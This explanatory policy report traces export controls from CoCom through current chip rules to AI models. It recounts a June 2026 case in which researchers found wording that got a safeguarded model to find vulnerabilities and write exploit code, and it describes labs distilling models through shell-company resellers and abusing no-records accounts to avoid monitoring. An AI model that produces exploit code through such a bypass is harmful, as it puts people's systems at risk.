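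In March 1988, a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. The three-year time limit for charging them with selling the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway's limit was two years, which its government proposed to raise to ten. Norway also had only six export licensing officials and Japan only 34, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office.

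No one established how much damage the sales did. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. King's College London notes that other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials also changed their minds about which machines had made the submarine propellers. The Soviet navy was making its own advances too, so the quieter submarines cannot all be attributed to Toshiba.

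### Whether CoCom delayed the Soviet Union

Much Western technology got through the controls. Wrubel cites a 1985 US government report that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects had benefited from Western technology. A panel of the US National Academies reviewed the intelligence and confirmed earlier reports of Soviet acquisitions, but could not yet judge whether the recent tightening of controls had worked.

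Later research has not found a large effect either. A Hoover Institution review reports that the Soviet Union never caught up with the United States in advanced technology, and that analysts mostly attribute this to failures inside the Soviet system. Even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial evidence that American policy made a significant difference.

One reason is that the Soviet Union made poor use of much of what it obtained. Soviet archives show ministries and institutes competing for scarce computing resources and allocating them badly, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The CIA had noticed the problem by 1969, writing that the Soviet system delayed the introduction of foreign technology even when the country had bought the equipment or copied the design. For example, the Soviet bloc's main series of large computers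 imitated the System/360, which IBM announced in 1964, but the first copies did not appear until the early 1970s. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to CoCom.

The best evidence that the controls worked is indirect. The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* points to how hard Moscow lobbied against them. That suggests the controls hurt the Soviet Union, though a buyer may also lobby against a mere nuisance. The Toshiba case is more persuasive. Soviet agents arranged a secret purchase with false papers, which they would have had little reason to do if Soviet factories could make an equally good machine or another country would sell one openly. CoCom had probably delayed Soviet access to that capability until the agents got around its rule.

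So the case that CoCom delayed some important items is reasonable, but the case that it held back Soviet technology as a whole is weak. Applying this result to China is also risky, because Chinese companies are far better than Soviet ministries were at turning foreign technology into products. China should therefore lose more than the Soviet Union did when controls work, and gain more when they leak.

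### Wassenaar and matching national lists

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. Its members wanted to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms and dual-use technology anywhere, so they did not aim the arrangement at a particular bloc.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
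| Members | Up to 17, all American allies | 42, including Russia but not China |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Changing the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Any member could block the sale of an embargoed item | Each government decides for itself |

Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of a listed machine tool to a Chinese factory. Under CoCom rules, Italy could not have sold the factory a similar machine unless Germany and every other member agreed. Under Wassenaar, Italy can approve such a sale the following month. If the tool is on one of the more sensitive lists, Italy has to notify the other members within 60 days, by which time the machine may already be in use.

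Adding an item to the lists requires Russia's consent, which is a serious problem for governments trying to restrict Russia. The lists also do not cover technology already in the public domain, so published methods are exempt, however useful they are.

Allies have worked around Russia by agreeing on controls among themselves and writing them into national law. Britain, France, Spain and Canada did this for quantum computers in 2023 or 2024, introducing controls with nearly identical technical thresholds, none of which Wassenaar had adopted. EU law helps by letting a member state add items to its own control list on grounds of public security.

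The United States added an incentive to this method in September 2024. The Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other advanced items, with a licence exception for exports to countries that had equivalent controls. If Britain controls a certain quantum computer in the same way as the United States, an American company can ship that computer to Britain without applying for a licence. The United States has less need to check the shipment because Britain will check any onward sale.

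List matching is faster than Wassenaar and gives Russia no veto, but it is looser than CoCom. Washington decides whose controls count as equivalent. Countries with identical lists can still treat applications quite differently, since nobody reviews their decisions on individual sales.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The controls on chipmaking equipment are the most important test of this approach so far. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China. Chinese factories could then have bought from Dutch and Japanese companies instead of American ones.

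The Netherlands already refused to license the sale to China of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for the better models of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Japan had added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list that July. Neither government named China as the target. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that the United States persuaded Japan to add the controls after a surge in equipment exports to China. Some Japanese politicians and executives feared that the decision would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that relied on Chinese customers.

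The biggest remaining gap is servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even when their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine. Servicing matters because these machines need constant adjustment and new parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron both keep full-time staff at customers' factories.

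China could also still buy many older machines. Republican senator Pete Ricketts complained in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the existing rules were a patchwork of restrictions on named entities, which Beijing could evade through front companies.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would close these gaps by law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, it would ban exports of immersion lithography systems, the more capable deep ultraviolet machines, to anywhere in China and put the main Chinese chipmakers under statutory restrictions. It would also restrict servicing and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

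The U.S. House draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, Washington would impose its own through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly all advanced chipmaking machines contain or depend on such technology. In December 2024 the United States applied the rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Under the MATCH Act, having similar controls would no longer be enough for an exemption. The draft says that Washington "should work closely with allies and partners", but it would also pressure them with the deadline and the threat of U.S. controls.

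The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July its supporters moved to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections.

By 9 December 2026 the MATCH Act was in the defence bill but not yet law. A vote could come that week, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to lobby against the act, which the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called "extremely ill-advised". The EU's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be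 postponed until 2027* (2026).

ChinaTalk doubts that the servicing ban would stop China's factories at once. Many of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Chinese suppliers could replace some of the parts, and Chinese tools for etching and depositing material are already close to the frontier. Lithography is the exception, because China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years if ASML's machines broke down for good.

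The United States has also tried to force allies to comply before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the comparison with the MATCH Act is imperfect. Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the profits of particular companies, and the Dutch and Japanese have had years of negotiation to prepare. Even so, CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that allied governments dislike having Congress dictate controls they expected to negotiate.

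### Uneven costs

Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies, or the allies will not keep cooperating. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, compared with total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. Every country that worries about China, including those with no toolmakers, would benefit if China's chip industry advanced more slowly.

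The bill's supporters also complain of uneven costs, but they think American companies bear more of them. ChinaTalk reports that servicing can bring in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income, and American firms have given up that work at China's advanced factories while their competitors continue. This is a fair complaint about the present rules, but it does not answer Park's, because making allied companies give up the same business would remove their advantage without compensating them.

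The loss may be smaller than the sales at risk. Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of its machines to other buyers because demand was so strong. A smaller toolmaker without a waiting list would find it harder to replace lost buyers.

Congress's defence bill exempts foreign companies' existing factories in China, including those of South Korea's Samsung and SK, from the new equipment controls, according to the newspaper Busan Ilbo (부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026)). This protects companies that run factories in China but does little for companies that sell machines to Chinese chipmakers. South Korea therefore gets a concession that the Netherlands was still asking for in December. Like CoCom's exceptions, the exemption weakens the restriction but makes it easier for an ally to accept.

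### From machines to copyable information

Controls on AI models would need much the same political conditions to succeed. Coalition members need to see the same threat, or at least get something in return for acting as if they do. The China dispute shows how quickly a rule can fail when an important ally stops believing in it. A coalition also needs officials who can check what companies tell them, preferably including some whose main job isn't promoting exports. MITI had sole charge of Japan's export licences, and a Japanese newspaper reported that a member of the ministry's staff had advised Toshiba Machine on evading the CoCom rules.

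Finding enough common ground on suppliers would be harder. Sweden and Switzerland, which were outside CoCom, could be awkward but usually cooperated because they wanted to avoid a serious confrontation with its members. For AI models, the main supplier outside the coalition is China itself. The coalition is much stronger in lithography because of ASML.

Model weights are harder to inspect than machine tools. An official visiting Toshiba Machine's factory could have counted the axes on a machine two storeys high, whereas a customs officer who opened a file of model weights would learn very little about what the model can do. Testers can measure its abilities before export, but the recipient can train it further and make the measurements obsolete.

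The propeller machines also needed a lot of help after they left Japan. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over 18 months to install them, and the contracts included five years of service. Each trip was a chance for someone to notice the fraud, and the supplier could have withdrawn its help. Stolen model weights need no such help, and because the owner still has the original, there is no missing item to reveal the theft.

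CoCom tried to control information as well as machines. Wrubel writes that by the 1980s Soviet buyers were less interested in finished products than in the know-how behind them. According to the National Academies, members responded by adding software to the list and addressing the export of technical know-how. The Toshiba case shows how little protection this gave. Kongsberg's part of the deal included propeller design software, which went to Leningrad under a false description, as the machines did.

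CoCom was also slow to update its list. In the 1979 review, members had to submit proposals at least four months before the review began, and a revised list took effect 60 days after they accepted it. The process therefore took at least six months, not counting time for argument. The American lead in AI may also be a matter of months, so a list of named models could be out of date before it took effect. Rules for models would have to describe abilities or set a moving threshold, as CoCom eventually tried to do for computers.

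Hosted access has more in common with a lithography machine, since both leave the customer dependent on the supplier from day to day. Unlike a lithography machine, however, a hosted model can be used to make another, because a customer can distil it into a new model.

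## How export law reaches AI models

Export law is easiest to apply to things that cross a border. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied it to a service, cutting off hosted access to two Anthropic models for 18 days, although customers had never held the weights. Several lawyers doubted that the department had this power, and allied governments have even less legal basis for such restrictions. The department has not since issued a general rule for models.

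### From item to licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main power over exports of civilian and dual-use items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out several steps for an exporter, such as an American lab that wants to send a model's weights to a research partner in Seoul.

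The lab first checks whether the weights fall under the regulations, which cover goods, software and technology but not most published information. The regulations define "technology" narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A jet engine blueprint qualifies because a factory needs it to make the engine. It is less obvious what a language model's weights are necessary for, apart from running the model.

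Next, the lab checks whether the weights are on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code that helps determine which destinations require a licence, and items not on the list can go to most countries without one. The list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026, so the lab could probably send them to Seoul without a licence.

The lab also has to work out what kind of transfer it is making. Sending the weights to Seoul is an export. If the partner forwards them to Singapore, that is a re-export, and American law still applies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If weights were a controlled item, letting a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa open the file in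 San Francisco would probably count as an export to China. The rule would not cover a Chinese colleague with a green card, because it does not treat US permanent residents as foreigners.

If the transfer needs a licence, BIS considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. How officials treat applications can matter more than the requirement itself. Allen and Goldston (2025) noted in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that applications to sell controlled chips to China generally faced a presumption of denial, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice.

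BIS can also impose a licence requirement without changing the list, by sending an is-informed letter that privately tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has regularly used these letters to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader restriction. A letter is fast, but other companies cannot read it to find out whether the same reasoning applies to them.

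### Why hosted access fits badly

A customer who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, and BIS has traditionally treated such access as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software in the cloud is not an export unless the provider also hands over technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies rely widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

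A 2016 BIS rule supports the same reading. Under that rule, a "release" must reveal the technology, so a brief look at an item or a theoretical chance of access does not necessarily count. A chatbot's answer reveals very little about how the chatbot works.

The best argument for treating use of a model as a release of technology is that distillation lets customers extract some of that technology bit by bit. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. By that logic, the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary use of a model a release either. This interprets the regulation well but understates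 the danger. Chinese labs have already distilled American models, so the law may be out of date.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on any access to it. He thinks controls on weights fit the law best. But they would affect only people who handle the files, such as a lab's foreign engineers, and not ordinary customers of a hosted model. The lab might need some of those engineers to fix the problem that worried the government.

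Outputs are a more promising target. If a model writes working code for breaking into a power company's network, that code might itself be controlled technology, because an attacker needs it to carry out the attack. This argument doesn't apply to a translated contract or a recipe. To justify blocking all use by foreigners, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and explain how an answer the model has not yet written can count as a release.

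In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 act to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, a reasonable inference, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Another bill, the ENFORCE Act, would let BIS require licences for exports of AI systems that may threaten national security, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*.

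For a coalition that only wants to exclude Russia, sanctions may be a better tool than export controls. The Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, so the Treasury does not have to treat a service as a shipment. But the law behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials", an exemption that protects the free flow of publications. A company could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

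### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added an entry for computer technology, 4E091, to the control list. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

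A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, under the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, it would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ and needed a licence.

Such a threshold is useful because a developer can calculate before training begins whether a model will exceed it. But it measures the computation used in training rather than the model's ability. As methods improve, a developer can make a better model with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold would have let through increasingly capable models. A distilled model could also stay under the threshold while matching some of the abilities of a model above it.

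The rule exempted open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason for this: nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it. The rule could therefore have restricted a closed-weight model while exempting an equally capable open-weight model that spreads more easily.

The licence requirement for closed weights applied worldwide. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* adds that the rule came with a new foreign direct product rule for weights, so it could also reach models made abroad with American technology. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under a US arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and the rest had caps on the computing power they could import. The 18 included Japan and South Korea but not Poland,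 a NATO member.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it. But BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. For 18 months, the regulations contained an entry for model weights that the government had said it would rescind, and Morrison Foerster says that exporters were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. Commerce used an is-informed letter when it wanted to restrict a model in June 2026.

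### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government certain powerful models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer says the review could last up to 30 days and that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

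Researchers at Amazon then found wording that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Their report reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter prohibiting it from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

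Unable to sort its users by nationality, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described it as a narrow trick that exposed minor weaknesses. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit code.

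Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government may have worried about what else the bypass could make the model do. But if Anthropic is right, a Chinese hacker could have gotten the same exploit code from a Chinese model. The directive would then have failed a basic test of export policy, foreign availability, which is the extent to which buyers can get a restricted item elsewhere.

The directive also caused trouble inside American companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers to look for any internal software that sent requests to the two models. If a Chicago bank had built Fable into a coding tool for its programmers, and one of them was an Indian citizen on a work visa, the bank might have been making a deemed export each time that programmer asked the tool for help.

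On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government. Stanciuc (2026) reported the case the next day in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the models' outputs were informational materials. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so a court had much less reason to rule on the case.

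The withdrawal came in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos, but not Fable, to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Mythos, the less protected model, came back first because its users were few enough to vet.

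On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that neither model needed a licence any longer, even for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned on 1 July. Bove calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about new bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

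The directive did little to exclude adversaries in particular, since for two weeks it excluded everyone. It was much more effective as pressure on Anthropic, and that pressure may extend to other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Every developer had seen two weeks earlier that the government might otherwise restrict a model by directive.

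### What the letter stated and what lawyers inferred

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

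The second provision is a strange basis for a worldwide ban. If Commerce feared that Chinese military intelligence would get hold of Fable, the regulation would support requiring a licence for sales that posed that risk, but the ban also covered customers with no obvious link to Chinese intelligence, such as a dentist in Toronto. Fake accounts can claim to be American as well as foreign, so they would be a weak reason for Commerce to restrict every foreign customer as a possible front. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or use.

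Lutnick's letter did not explain why using a model counts as an export, or which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Lawyers proposed the explanations based on distillation and dangerous outputs while trying to work out what the government might argue. Some were also guessing which statute it was relying on. Before the letter became public, Just Security thought Commerce might be relying on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein, who also had not seen the text, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

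In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that an is-informed letter does not need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that a licence application does. Kessler also said that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre carries out such assessments.

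This answers only part of the objection. In June four members of Congress from both parties had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) treats that process as a condition of using the first provision Lutnick cited. Kessler's explanation concerns is-informed letters, which fall under the second provision. If the second provision cannot support a worldwide ban, Commerce needs the first, which makes the missing review important.

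At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. By then BIS had not added anyone to its public Entity List since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

### Still no general rule for models

Kessler told the committee to expect more rules on releases of frontier models. The main AI rule BIS has issued since then, in November 2026, is about chips. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

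The November rule restricts remote use of chips but leaves open whether remote use is an export. The licence requirement applies to the chips themselves, even after they arrive. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence if it starts supplying a lot of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (BIS's measure for chips), which is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100s.

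BIS could not easily copy this approach for a model that runs in Virginia, because nothing physical has left the country that a licence could cover. It might work for a model that a developer copies to a data centre in Ireland, since those weights cross a border. A rule that covered only overseas copies would give developers a reason to serve foreign customers from the United States.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category for items that it wants to control before it has written a proper entry. BIS could publish a technical description of the models that worry it, so that every developer would know which models were covered. This would solve the problem of secrecy but not that of hosted access, because BIS would still have to settle what counts as exporting such a model.

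Review is voluntary for now, but developers remember what happened in June. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What allied governments could do

An ally that wanted to match an American control on models would have to act under its own law. Wassenaar can take up to three years to add an item to its lists, even in favourable conditions. Allen and Goldston found that allied governments can generally control unlisted items on their own but have much weaker powers over particular buyers, uses and services. The table is based on their account of the EU, Japan and South Korea.

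| Government | Can it add a model to its control list? | Can it restrict a named buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Brussels cannot require it. A member state can act alone for reasons of public security or human rights | Only through sanctions |
| United Kingdom | Yes, by ministerial order under the Export Control Act 2002 | Through sanctions, or case by case where it suspects a military use |
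| Japan | Yes, under its foreign exchange and trade law of 1949 | Yes, but its list covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but with narrower powers than the United States has |

These powers work best for weights, which a company can send abroad as a file. The Netherlands used the EU's public-security provision for chipmaking machines and could probably use it for a model, but its decision would bind only Dutch exporters. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that EU member states still make and enforce their own export controls, and that the EU has no equivalent of BIS. If France restricted a French model, a German company could keep exporting a similar one until Germany restricted it too.

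The chipmaking controls give some idea of how quickly other governments can act. After the United States announced its rules in October 2022, the Netherlands took more than eight months to issue its regulation and about another two to bring it into force. Japan's controls took nine months. Much of that time probably went on diplomacy, so a government that already agreed with Washington could move faster. Even so, a few months is far longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic had, and about as long as the lead the controls would protect.

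Allies have one fast way to control exports of unlisted items. Under EU and British rules, the authorities can tell an exporter that an item needs a licence because it may be going to a military user in a country under an arms embargo. Britain extended its version to China in 2022. It could use that power to stop a London lab from sending model weights to a Chinese army institute, but it would struggle to block a transfer to a Chinese online retailer, which might pass the model on to the army or might only use it to answer customers' complaints.

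Hosted access is the biggest gap, because allied controls on services apply only to work connected with weapons of mass destruction, and the governments that Allen and Goldston studied read that phrase more narrowly than the United States does. When the United States barred its citizens from helping to make advanced chips in China, it reasoned that the chips could contribute to such weapons. No ally in their survey accepts that reasoning for chips, so they would probably resist it for chatbots too. The EU might be able to avoid this problem, because its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union. But it is unclear whether typing questions into a model meets that definition, and much the same question is unsettled under American law.

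Most allied controls also stop at the border, since no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated much of the purpose of the requirement. An AI company could similarly avoid controls by training its next model abroad.

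South Korea could also use its law protecting industrial technology. According to an industry report that Allen and Goldston cite, Seoul has used it many times to stop companies from transferring technology to mainland China, even when the technology had no direct link to weapons. This law could suit AI better than a military test because the government would only have to show that the transfer would hurt South Korean industry. It would be less useful for a model like A.X K1, whose weights are already free to download.

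China has gone further than any of these allies in copying American powers. Since 2020 it has passed at least five laws on economic security. It can now restrict named foreign companies, apply controls outside its borders, and require licences for unlisted items that might endanger its "national security or national interests". The law leaves those terms largely undefined, so Beijing could probably block the export of a Chinese model faster than most democracies could do the same with their own.

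## Selling AI while excluding some buyers

American law lets AI developers sell most Chinese companies hosted access to their models, so the developers choose whom to turn away. They sell online to customers they never meet, and checks that stop an ordinary user in Shanghai have done much less to stop Chinese AI labs. By Anthropic's count, five of those labs had about 190 million exchanges with its models between March and July 2026.

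### From sign-up to use

Suppose a software firm in Lisbon wants to use an American model to answer its customers' emails. The developer can check where the firm is, who owns it, who is signing up and how it pays. It can then monitor how the firm uses the model, though all these checks also flag some honest people.

A developer can usually tell which country a request comes from by its internet address. But if a reseller in another country forwards the request, the developer sees only the reseller's address. OpenAI supports only the countries on a published list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers who travel elsewhere may have trouble logging in and may keep seeing an error message after they get home.

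A name and an email address do little to prove who a customer is. Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when it sees suspicious activity, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Requiring a passport from everyone would keep out more impostors, but honest customers would have to trust the company with a copy. A passport also shows nationality, but company rules mostly don't restrict access on that basis. A Chinese student in Boston can use Claude, for example, though the June 2026 directive would have barred that student.

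Checking who owns a buyer takes more work. A company register may list directors and shareholders without showing who ultimately controls the company. Anthropic says that the Chinese lab MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The reseller offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

Developers can also check which country a customer's bank card was issued in. OpenAI blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. This check would block a researcher who has just moved from Shanghai to Berlin and still uses a Chinese card, and it might let through someone with a stolen German card.

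A developer learns most about a customer once the customer starts using the model. The developer can then see the requests, their timing and whether many accounts are acting together, but not what the customer does with the answers. Monitoring requires records, and some business customers, such as law firms, want the developer to keep none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that researchers tied to adversarial states abused these no-records arrangements to avoid detection.

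That report also gives a rough idea of what a perfect filter would block. In its work on biological misuse, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses.

### Three companies' rules

Anthropic has the strictest ownership rule of the three leading American developers. It already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies kept signing up through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported countries, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to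 share data or help the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary offers little protection against this.

Anthropic's rule is broader than the Commerce Department's suspended Affiliates Rule, which applied only to companies owned by parties on certain government lists. On its face, Anthropic's rule excludes the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars because China's Geely owns most of it. But the rule is narrower when a listed Chinese company owns exactly half of a joint venture. That stake would have triggered the Affiliates Rule but falls just short of Anthropic's threshold, so Anthropic's rule would apply only if the company controlled the venture in some other way.

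Layers of ownership make the rule harder to apply. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. The Shanghai company's indirect stake in the Dublin firm is only 36%, but it can control the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's wording about control would probably cover this case, but Anthropic would first have to find out who owned the holding company.

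An Anthropic executive put the cost of the rule in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The company's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so it could afford the loss.

OpenAI and Google decide which buyers to exclude mainly by location. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that in July 2026 both companies confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that Washington accuses of links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list does not bar American companies from selling AI to the firms on it. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

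| Developer | Customer in mainland China | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses | Refuses if the Chinese parent controls it |
| OpenAI | Refuses direct access | Accepts some companies where it can monitor for misuse |
| Google | Restricts by location | Accepts under terms of service that forbid distillation |

A reasonable argument for the looser rules is that a company buying under its own name is easier to watch than one hiding behind a reseller, and the seller can cut it off. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the matter to the US government. But by then the users had already received the model's outputs. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks developers should deny their most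 advanced models to companies based in China, wherever those companies log in from.

Anthropic's rules are also less effective because its competitors' rules differ. An Alibaba subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can buy a comparable model from a competitor, so Anthropic loses the sale with little effect on Alibaba.

### How a sale can transfer capability

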